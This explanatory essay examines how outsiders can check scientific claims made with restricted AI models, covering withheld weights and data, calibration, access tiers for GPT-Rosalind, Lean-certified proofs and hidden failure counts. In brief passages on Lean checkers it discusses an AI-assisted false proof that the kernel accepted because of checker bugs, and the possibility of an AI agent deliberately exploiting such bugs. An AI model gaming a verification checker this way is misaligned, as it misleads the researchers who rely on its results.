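# Open-science verification of results from restricted AI models

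## What does it take to check a scientific claim, and what does a restricted AI model withhold?

Science depends on researchers checking one another's work, so journals and colleagues expect anyone who announces a result to share enough of the data and method for others to test it. Some of the most capable AI models now used in research make this difficult, because their developers withhold them from most of the scientists who would do the checking. A *restricted model* here means a scientific AI model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) outsiders cannot inspect, and which only approved users, or nobody outside the developer, may query. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's weights private, but ChatGPT does not count as restricted because anyone can query it.

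In *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?*, Hammersley (2026) complains that only a select few researchers, often employed by the developers, have access to the best models and the tooling and computing power to use them well. Whether that harms science depends on what openness is for. In *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI*, Carly (2026), who has worked in open science for many years, agrees with Casey Greene that rigor is the goal and openness is the way to reach it. If they are right, we need to know which checks are impossible when a model is closed, and whether other checks can replace them.

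### Reproduction, replication and peer review

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine defined two terms in their 2019 report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science*, partly because some fields had been using them in opposite senses. *Reproduction* means getting consistent results from the same input data, with the same code, methods and conditions of analysis. *Replication* means getting consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data. When a result depends on an AI model, the model counts as part of the code, so reproduction requires the same model.

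Suppose a laboratory asks a model which of five candidate proteins will stick to a target involved in some disease. The model picks the third, and an experiment in the laboratory gives the same result.

To reproduce the prediction, a second team gives the same files and prompt to the same version of the model. This catches a miscopied sequence, an unreported step, or an answer that the model gives only one time in twenty. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the team has to compare results over a number of runs. Reproducing the prediction does not detect a faulty experiment. To replicate the finding, a third team makes the protein afresh and measures the binding, preferably with a different instrument. That can expose a contaminated sample, a fluke or a quirk of the measuring method, though a failed replication does not by itself show which laboratory made the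 mistake.

Peer reviewers read the manuscript and look for missing controls, misused statistics and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. They seldom rerun anything, so they can miss a software bug or an invented number.

The example contains two claims that are easy to confuse. "The third protein binds the target" is a claim about the world, which any competent laboratory can test without access to the model. "This model can pick out the binder" is a claim about the model, and testing it requires running the model on new cases. Restricting access therefore hinders checking the second claim far more than the first. Some claims about the world hardly need a laboratory. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-open problem in algebra, and posted it with links to an online calculator.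 The calculation doesn't depend on which model found the counterexample, and Hammersley recounts that mathematicians were validating and discussing it within a day.

### What a developer can withhold

Researchers can have different degrees of access to a model. *Black-box access* lets them only send queries and read the answers, while *white-box access* lets them inspect the weights and the computation inside. A developer can also withhold material surrounding the model, and each omission prevents a different check.

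| What the developer withholds | What an outsider then cannot do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Examine the internal computation, or keep a fixed copy so that a rerun in five years uses the same model |
| Code, including prompts, tool settings and scoring scripts | Trace a bug, or repeat the analysis step by step |
| Training data | Tell a prediction from a remembered answer |
| Reasoning, meaning the working a model writes before its answer | See what evidence the answer rests on and where an argument failed |
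| Failed outputs | Work out how many attempts lie behind one success |
| The right to query | Reproduce any answer, or try the model on new cases |

Training data can raise questions even in mathematics, where the answer itself is open to inspection. The New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster wondered whether sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had contributed to OpenAI's solution of a major problem. According to Carly, who cites a *New York Times* report, the company first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from such use had helped improve its models. It later said that such an influence was impossible in Buckmaster's case. The later answer may well be right, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it without the training records.

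Failed outputs matter when checking a result, because the score of the best attempt doesn't show how the others did. In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a restricted model for the life sciences, and reported a test run with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies with AI. The test used unpublished RNA sequences and compared the model with 57 earlier scores from human experts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the best of ten submissions from the model ranked above the 95th percentile of experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at generating sequences.

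"Best of ten" matters a good deal here because keeping the highest of ten scores raises the result even without unusual skill. An entrant of ordinary expert skill who made ten independent attempts and kept the best would land, on average, at about the 91st percentile of single attempts (10/11). By that comparison, the 84th percentile is no evidence of unusual skill, and the 95th is only mildly impressive. The comparison is rough because ten runs of one model are not equivalent to ten independent experts, the experts' own scores may have been the best of several attempts, and OpenAI does not explain whether it chose the best submission before or after scoring. Readers can make even this rough correction only because OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts.

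### Calibration

Many scientific models attach a probability to an answer, and *calibration* is how closely those probabilities match how often the answers prove true. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the claims it puts at 80% are true. Researchers can check this by collecting settled claims, grouping them by stated probability and counting how many in each group were true. The figures below are invented.

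| Stated probability | Claims | Proved true | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 98 | 49% |
| 70% | 200 | 142 | 71% |
| 80% | 200 | 158 | 79% |
| 95% | 200 | 154 | 77% |

This imaginary model is well calibrated up to 80% confidence and overconfident above that. A laboratory that acted only on its near-certain claims would expect 10 failures in 200 and get 46. Grouping the claims by confidence shows this gap, which an average over the whole table would partly hide.

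A model can be well calibrated without being useful. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the developer's public report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test with five closely similar proteins, exactly one of which binds the target. A model that gave each protein a 20% chance of binding would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose between them. An assessor therefore also wants to know how far the probabilities move from the base rate, and whether they move in the right direction.

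Counting also takes many cases. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test for its general-purpose GPT-6.2 in which the model reads the context of an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had obtained but not yet made public. If a perfectly calibrated model gave all 21 hypotheses an 80% probability, there would be about a 95% chance that between 14 and 20 of them (67% to 95%) would succeed, so a set of this size could expose gross overconfidence but little else. Keeping the results private keeps them out of the training data, but it also prevents outsiders from drawing up the table themselves.

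### Scientist AI in outline

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose *Scientist AI*, a design centered on such probabilities. The AI would explain the world from observations and have no goals of its own. They call it *non-agentic*, meaning that it does not select its outputs to bring about outcomes in the world, and they consider it safer for that reason than an AI trained to act.

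The proposed system has a world model, which generates theories to account for the data, and an inference machine, which takes a question and its context and predicts the probability that a given answer is true. The theories supply the explanations, which are statements that would support an answer if they were true. A user would see a summary of these explanations and could ask for a deeper account of why each step is justified, much as scientists question one another in peer review. Another AI could also do the questioning.

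Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail that withholds a prediction if releasing it would influence the world in a way that breaches ethical guidelines. Their example is a forecast that sways an election. A second instance of the system could run the guardrail. The same mechanism could vet other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes various harms and blocking the action when the risk exceeds what people have decided to tolerate.

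The probabilities let an outsider check the model's calibration by filling in a table like the one above, but the guardrail limits this check. If it withholds one answer in five, mostly about dangerous pathogens, the table shows the model's calibration on the remaining topics but not on pathogens. An outsider also can't tell whether an answer was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing, unless the developer publishes a record of refusals or lets an auditor read one.

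### Why developers close models

Developers restrict models to prevent misuse and theft and to protect commercial value. These reasons often appear together but call for different kinds of restriction.

A developer who fears that a model might help someone build a biological weapon has to control who can query the model and what it answers. The developer also has to keep the weights private, because anyone with a copy could train the model to stop refusing. But the risk of misuse is not a reason to hide how often the model fails at ordinary enzyme chemistry, or how many attempts came before a published success.

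Theft is a different problem because the developer can give the public access as long as it guards the weights and watches for customers who collect answers in bulk to train a rival model. OpenAI does roughly this with its general models. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists* (November 2026), the company offers free ChatGPT to up to 200,000 researchers worldwide without releasing the weights.

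A company with a commercially valuable model wants people to pay for queries, but it also wants to keep its data, methods and failed attempts from competitors. When Google DeepMind first published AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting molecular structures, it did not release the code.

Another reason for secrecy is that a public test set can leak into training data, so later scores may reflect memorization. OpenAI gives this reason for withholding LabWorkBench, which tests how well a model links changes in a laboratory procedure to their results. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes the data as "proprietary and thus uncontaminated". Keeping the data private does help prevent contamination, but it also means that only OpenAI can confirm the score. A trusted third party could hold the test instead, which would keep most of the benefit and allow confirmation from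 outside the company.

A developer's stated reason for restricting a model can justify some restrictions and leave others unexplained. Fear of misuse explains why a developer vets users, but a developer who also withholds the model's failure rate needs a separate argument for that.

### GPT-Rosalind in 2026

GPT-Rosalind is an example of how these motives combine. In April 2026, OpenAI opened it to qualified business customers in the United States, saying the limits were meant to guard against biological misuse. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with clear public benefit, have governance and misuse controls in place, and restrict the model to approved users in secure settings. In June, OpenAI released an updated model and extended access to eligible organizations worldwide. It ended the research preview in September.

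OpenAI relies mainly on vetting users to prevent misuse. It trained the June version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though the model still refuses malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. The company monitors use and can revoke access, but it doesn't automatically block unsafe answers as they appear. Because this approach depends on knowing who the users are, it has to exclude anonymous journal referees.

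Under the current rules in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organizations apply for one of two access tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments, and provides the 5.5 model under stricter monitoring. Research covers frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organizations can use. Approval for Discovery does not carry over to Research. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a separate program for vetted developers and government partners who work on biological defense.

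On October 15, 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT‑Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced a separate route that gives eligible academic laboratories sponsored access. Only laboratories at US universities can apply, through the principal investigator or another designated lead. They receive free seats but no access to the API, the interface through which a program can send a model thousands of queries and record the answers. Without the API, a calibration study of 800 claims, otherwise routine, is tedious. Approval for one laboratory does not extend to other departments. A university laboratory in Brazil or Germany has to qualify through the institutional route and pay.

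Approved users also may not give outsiders access to the model through a product, an API, an agent or a service. Authors therefore cannot set up a page where readers rerun a paper's queries. They might rerun a reader's query themselves and report the results, but the reader would then have to trust the authors, which reproduction is supposed to make unnecessary.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on October 30, describes the newest model's data and training, then reports tests of useful ability in medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied life sciences. A longer group of tests covers hazards, including troubleshooting virology experiments, predicting whether altered shells of a gene-therapy virus will package properly, and a screen of how coronaviruses enter cells. The card also discusses cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and the vetting of users. None of the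 evaluation sections is devoted to calibration.

The published record on the June model is easier to assess because OpenAI released scores with it. In its only sentence about training data, OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 further on data related to beneficial life-science capability, so readers can't tell whether a particular paper or data set was included. Several of the test sets are also private, including 52 laboratory procedures that experts wrote with deliberate errors for the model to find, and binding results for 43 protein targets.

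The scores are modest. OpenAI reports that the June model scored 21.6% on GeneBench, which requires complete genomics analyses, against 20.4% for the general-purpose GPT-5.5. On MedChemBench, a medicinal chemistry test, it scored 27.5% against 25.1%. It did better on LabWorkBench, with 63.2% against 55.8%. Nearly four in five of its GeneBench analyses were wrong, which is a strong reason to check its work. The 1.2-point gap on GeneBench is also hard to interpret. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, each set would have needed about 9,000 questions for a gap that small to be two standard errors from zero. Far fewer may be enough when both models answer the same questions, but calculating how many requires per-question results, and the announcement gives only totals.

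An approved laboratory might use GPT-Rosalind to find a gene worth testing in a set of tumor data, switch the gene off in cultured cells, and publish a paper reporting that growth slowed. Another laboratory can repeat the cell experiment. It can probably also rerun much of the data processing, because OpenAI gives all Codex users the plugins that do this work and says they preserve a record of files, filters and settings. Torres (2026), in *No. 024*, notes that Rosalind Workbench, OpenAI's research environment, similarly attaches a record of origin to each result, though the whole system runs inside one closed vendor.

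The choice of gene is harder to check. A reader without access cannot find out whether the model would pick the same gene if run again or if the prompt were worded slightly differently, or whether its training data included a paper that mentioned the gene. A reader with Discovery access can try the prompt, but if the authors used GPT-6 Rosalind Research, the reader is testing a different model.

The reader also cannot see how many genes the model suggested. If the authors tested forty genes that have no effect, at the usual 5% significance threshold, at least one would appear to work by chance 87% of the time. Repeating the cell experiment would probably expose the error, but it would take weeks. A full log of the model's suggestions and the tests that followed could expose it in an afternoon, if the reader had reason to believe the log was complete.

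## Which AI results can be checked from the output alone?

A reader without access to GPT-Rosalind cannot test whether the model would select the same gene if run again. For some other kinds of result, lack of access hardly matters because the output contains everything needed to check the claim. An *output-only check* tests a claim using what the model produced, without access to the model. It works best on *certificates*, which are outputs that anyone can check mechanically regardless of their source, such as formal proofs.

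### Why checking can cost less than finding

Suppose a model outputs the factorization 8,051 = 83 × 97. Finding these factors by trial division takes 23 divisions, one for each prime up to 83, but checking them takes one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, while trial division could take longer than the age of the universe.

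Formal proofs extend this to whole arguments. The prover writes in a language such as Lean, where each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. Finding the steps may take months of false starts, but the kernel only has to check the final version. The software engineer Adam Langley writes in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that once the statement is correct, in theory only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents.

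Many claims cannot be checked from the output alone. If the claim is that a certain molecule binds a target, the developer can give outsiders the molecule to test. But outsiders may have to repeat the whole search to check that no other molecule binds better. The same problem applies to claims that a drug has no side effects or that a result has no simpler explanation.

The table ranks six kinds of output by how much an outsider can settle without the model.

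| Output | What an outsider does | What stays open afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Reads the statement and runs one or more checkers | Whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean |
| Counterexample | Computes whether the object has the stated properties | Usually very little |
| Designed molecule | Makes it and measures it | How many other designs failed, and whether the effect holds outside the test |
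| Analysis of public data | Reruns the calculation and tries other reasonable methods | Whether the data are sound, and which analyses the developer dropped |
| Causal theory | Derives a new prediction and tests it | Whether a rival theory predicts the same thing |
| Bare probability | Waits for the outcome | Nearly everything, since an 80% forecast that fails may still have been reasonable |

The top two places could be swapped. An explicit counterexample, like the one to the Jacobian conjecture, may need only a calculator to check, while a long formal proof needs specialized software that could itself contain bugs. The larger drop in checkability comes at the designed molecule, because checking it or anything ranked below it requires either a laboratory or judgment. Probabilities come last because researchers can only score many of them together.

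### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Bernhard Riemann formulated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof made with Claude.

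The release consisted of a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. Alpöge had also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages, which would have taken a referee almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day, and he chose not to publish it.

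Volunteers certified the proof in about a day, using four questions from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging AI-generated Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted the guide on the blog Xena eight days earlier. The questions are whether the formal statement matches the real one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the checker.

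A computer can't fully check whether a Lean statement matches the intended theorem, because the theorem is stated in ordinary mathematical language. Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that made a hard statement easy would be worse, since Lean would accept the proof and readers would credit the model with a theorem it had not proved.

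With the Riemann hypothesis, the comparison was unusually easy. Mathlib, the Lean community's library of formal mathematics, already contained the statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on it more than a year before the proof appeared. Alpöge used that definition, so nobody had to wonder whether the model had shaped the statement to suit its proof. In ordinary notation, the statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not a negative even integer, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. The exclusion of 1 is a technicality, since the zeta function has no finite value there but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

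Other theorems require far more reading. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

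Compiling the code is mechanical, but it can take a very large computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had 13 million lines. His machine ran out of memory, and the proof compiled only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An outsider who borrows the developer's hardware is not fully independent. The Riemann proof avoided this problem. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof file.

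Code can compile and still prove something other than the claimed theorem, for instance if it redefines a term somewhere in those 17 million lines. The volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that this statement exactly matched Alpöge's theorem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also checked which axioms the proof uses, since an author could add the desired conclusion as an axiom. He found only Lean's three standard axioms (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

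### Bugs in the checker

Buzzard's fourth question had become urgent that summer. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof", which the kernel accepted even though it was wrong. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of one kind of definition. This allowed the code to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

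A second checker, nanoda, should have caught this. Chris Bailey had written it independently in another programming language, and it inspected the part the kernel skipped. But the version that accepted Kumar's false proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, and the proof happened to use both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a public report of the nanoda bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example.

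Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as a reason to doubt extra checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Some contrary evidence emerged two days later. According to de Moura, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. This only partly answers Paulson, because Selsam was looking for bugs rather than checking theorems that someone had put forward. Still, it suggests that an up-to-date second checker is worth running.

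By October, Lean had a stronger defense in con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. Claude wrote it under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. A contradiction has none, so con-leche cannot accept one unless set theory is inconsistent or the software that compiles and runs the checker has a bug. To guard against such a bug, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into the programming language Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to occur in two unrelated compilers to go unnoticed.

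Claude wrote the checker con-leche and its soundness proof, and also helped produce the Riemann proof. The checker and the Riemann proof could therefore contain *correlated errors*, which are mistakes that occur together because they share a source. The risk is slight in this case because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof, and checkers that do not come from Claude also accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not yet seen an AI agent deliberately cheat by trying to exploit a Lean bug unless someone explicitly asked it to.

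The Riemann proof went through all of this. Lean's own checker replayed all 175,187 files and rejected none. Nanoda accepted the full exported proof, about 62 gigabytes unpacked, in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. By comparison, Alpöge's timeline for finding the proof covers about six weeks. The checkers ran on an inert export, a plain record of the proof steps, so malicious code hidden in the Lean files could not have interfered.

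No checker rejected the proof, but the copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with a recent Lean release could not check it because they did not support one type of definition in it. The newest con-leche did support that type. Maier notes that a separate single-threaded run of the official kernel over the whole export was still going on the morning of November 22.

On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis are correct. They certified only the original hypothesis. Alpöge's code contains four other theorems, including a version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Sutherland reports that con-leche matched and accepted all five theorems. The proof does not cover the much broader families of functions that "generalized Riemann hypothesis" often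 refers to.

### Accepting a proof that nobody can explain

Mathematicians mostly accepted the result within days. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything fishy was approximately zero. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. Aaronson also predicted that mathematicians would not be satisfied with 17 million lines and would need years to distill the ideas. Buzzard waited for the tool that compares statements to finish. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester was more surprised by the 250,000 pages than by the claim.

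On the day Alpöge released the code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a very different proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. It ran to 940 pages, which the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months studying. Some eight hours after the post, Vakil reported that AI models had helped several people find problems in the proof. Because the proof was readable, critics could point to particular steps. Still, a day of computing was enough to settle whether a proof that nobody had read was correct, while months of reading by an expert had not settled this for Masullo's proof.

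The certificate also made the developer's motives irrelevant to checking the result. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and some people commented on the timing. Alpöge rejected the cynical interpretation. With most corporate research, readers would have to decide whom to believe, but here they can check the certificate with the kernel.

Nobody can yet explain the proof from end to end, including Alpöge, who admits to not having mastered large parts of it. The note gives only fragments. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians used to prove a similar hypothesis for certain curves. That method relies on polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this effect with a long chain of theta lifts, which transfer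 functions from one group of symmetries to another. On a first look, the mathematician Terence Tao saw much of modern number theory in the code. He ranked the result the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced that day.

How much the gap matters depends on what someone wants from the proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without anyone understanding why the hypothesis is true. But a mathematician who hopes to adapt the method to other L-functions needs the ideas behind the proof, which a certificate does not supply. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler and plans a proper write-up.

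Even before November, mathematicians had begun to separate proof from explanation. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that they were using Lean to time-stamp their claims to theorems before writing them up in explainable form.

### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI took longer to give outsiders anything to check. It announced on September 21, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it didn't publish the work until October 6. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*'s count of 377 results, while most other accounts give 372 groups of related results, spread over 722 manuscripts. Nobody outside OpenAI could query the model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to the company, most results came from a single prompt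 to a single AI agent.

This release was much more uneven for outsiders to check than the Riemann proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Counterexamples, which are often easier to check by hand, made up 78 of the results, or about a fifth. Some of these may also have had certificates.

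Buzzard looked at the Lean code a month later. Of the 290 theorems released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and had released whatever formal work accompanied each paper. A reader who took "includes Lean code" to mean that a computer had checked the main theorem would have been wrong in about one case in eight.

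As of November 12, nobody had systematically checked the release against Buzzard's four questions. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures and pointed out that nothing prevents people from running the tests. That is an advantage of the format, but a certificate gives less assurance if nobody has run it than if dozens of people have. The Riemann proof attracted volunteers because the problem was the most famous in mathematics, but hundreds of lesser theorems depend on the same limited pool of people.

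More than half the papers had no Lean code, so people or other AI models have to check them by reading. OpenAI warned of possible errors, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). A sign error soon forced the withdrawal of three papers without Lean code, and Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics.

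A valid Lean proof may also fail to support the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean version of OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. An AI's translation of an argument into Lean is usually considered successful if Lean accepts it. If the original has a gap, the AI can fill it or take another route in Lean, but the gap remains in the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any fixed level of a standard scale of unsolvable problems, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every text.

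This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't make the Navier–Stokes theorem doubtful. If the formal statement is right and the checkers accept the proof, the theorem is true. But a student who reads the paper may learn a different argument from the one the computer checked. Torres points out that this objection doesn't apply to Alpöge's proof, because it has no written version.

The best-organized part of OpenAI's mathematics was a smaller August release of ten results with Lean proofs. It included a file listing each main theorem, where to find it and which axioms it uses. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, this meant that anyone checking the translation into Lean had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

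### How many attempts?

With the October release, OpenAI said the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, a number that developers often leave out. The 372 groups amount to about 9% of these, and the full solutions to about 6%. Leech and colleagues call the result insanely impressive, though well below the 45% rate in an earlier announcement by OpenAI. In September, before the company gave out such figures, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on an unconfirmed rumor that OpenAI had tried around 500 problems to get its ten August solutions.

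The disclosure followed advice from mathematicians. A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study that OpenAI had been consulting, set out what a laboratory should publish. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 survey replies. For each result, the group wants the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. For a large batch, it also wants to know how the laboratory chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. The group would prefer that laboratories stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models altogether.

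OpenAI partly followed the advice. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports the average amount of computing used, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and statistics on attempted problems. But the company published prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results. It also put everything in its own GitHub repository, although the group had asked for one that no AI laboratory controls.

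The 3,600 or so failures don't affect whether a certified theorem is true, and matter only for judging the model. Without a certificate, failures also matter for judging the result, because a model that makes enough attempts will eventually produce a wrong proof that looks right. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, an account of its entries in an earlier mathematics challenge, says that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, as chosen by people. This is a sensible way to find a good proof, but it can also select a wrong proof that looks convincing.

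### The A-Lab and its released data

In laboratory science, an outsider can seldom settle a claim by running a program, so verification depends heavily on what the developer releases with the claim. One example is the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023). Computer models proposed compounds predicted to be stable, robots mixed and heated powders to make them, and machine learning interpreted the results and suggested new recipes. The team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

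To identify each product, the A-Lab aimed X-rays at the powder and compared the resulting pattern with the one the predicted crystal should give. The team published these data. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) examined the products one by one and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

One problem was poor automated fitting of the X-ray patterns. The critics also found a deeper problem in the predictions, which gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real materials, different elements often share positions at random, so a powder whose X-ray pattern is close to the predicted one may be a disordered material that chemists already know. The A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, acknowledged that a person could fit the patterns better but defended the work as a demonstration of what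 an autonomous laboratory can do.

The critics needed the X-ray patterns, but not the robots or the models. If the team had released only a list of 41 formulas, a skeptic would have had to make the powders again, and identifying them by the same method might well have reproduced the mistake.

### What an 11% success rate hides when nobody reports it

OpenAI's protein designs of November 2026 again raise the question of how many attempts were made, and they have no certificate that could be checked instead. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the company reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. UA.News, summarizing a report in *Nature*, said about 11% of the designs bound their targets.

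Any laboratory with the sequence of a successful design can make the protein and test it. But suppose OpenAI had published only eleven working proteins. At an 11% success rate, it would have needed about 100 designs to get them. A model with a 1% success rate would have needed about 1,100, and its eleven proteins would pass the same tests. Outsiders could confirm that both sets of proteins work, but they could not tell from the tests that one model's success rate was eleven times the other's.

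A laboratory deciding whether to use the model would quickly notice the difference between the two rates. For a 95% chance of finding at least one binder, it would have to test 26 designs at the higher rate and 299 at the lower one, assuming that designs succeed independently and at the same rate for every target. Real targets differ in difficulty, so the actual numbers would vary.

Hidden failures can also cast doubt on individual successes, because laboratory tests are sometimes wrong. For example, a test might detect every real binder but also give a positive result for 2% of proteins that do not bind.

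| | 11% success rate | 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real binders | 110 | 10 |
| False positives | about 18 | about 20 |
| Share of positives that are false | 14% | 66% |

Both developers would report positive results from the same test. Readers should believe most of the first developer's results and few of the second's, but they can't tell the two cases apart without knowing how many designs failed.

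The disclosed 11% success rate describes a combined system, because OpenAI used specialized biology models to help supply sequences and choose candidates. Before crediting GPT-6.2 with the success, a reader would want to know the rate those models reach without it. Binding is also only an early step toward a useful drug.

### What the output leaves out

Readers can't find some errors by checking the output, however carefully, because it doesn't contain the evidence of them. For example, when a developer withholds the model's reasoning, readers can't tell whether the model identified a tumor gene from the data or repeated it from a paper. If it repeated the gene from a paper, researchers have much less reason to trust its next proposal about a less familiar tumor.

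Omitted alternative explanations are a different problem, because outsiders can sometimes supply them. A model might find in public health records that coffee drinkers get more lung cancer and wrongly conclude that coffee is a cause. Anyone can rerun the calculation and get the same number, but the analysis ignores smoking, which used to be more common among coffee drinkers. A reader who thinks of smoking can test it with the same data, and a rival AI model might help generate such alternatives. Rerunning the published analysis won't generate them, nor will it show whether the developer tried an analysis that included smoking, saw the effect disappear, and didn't report it.

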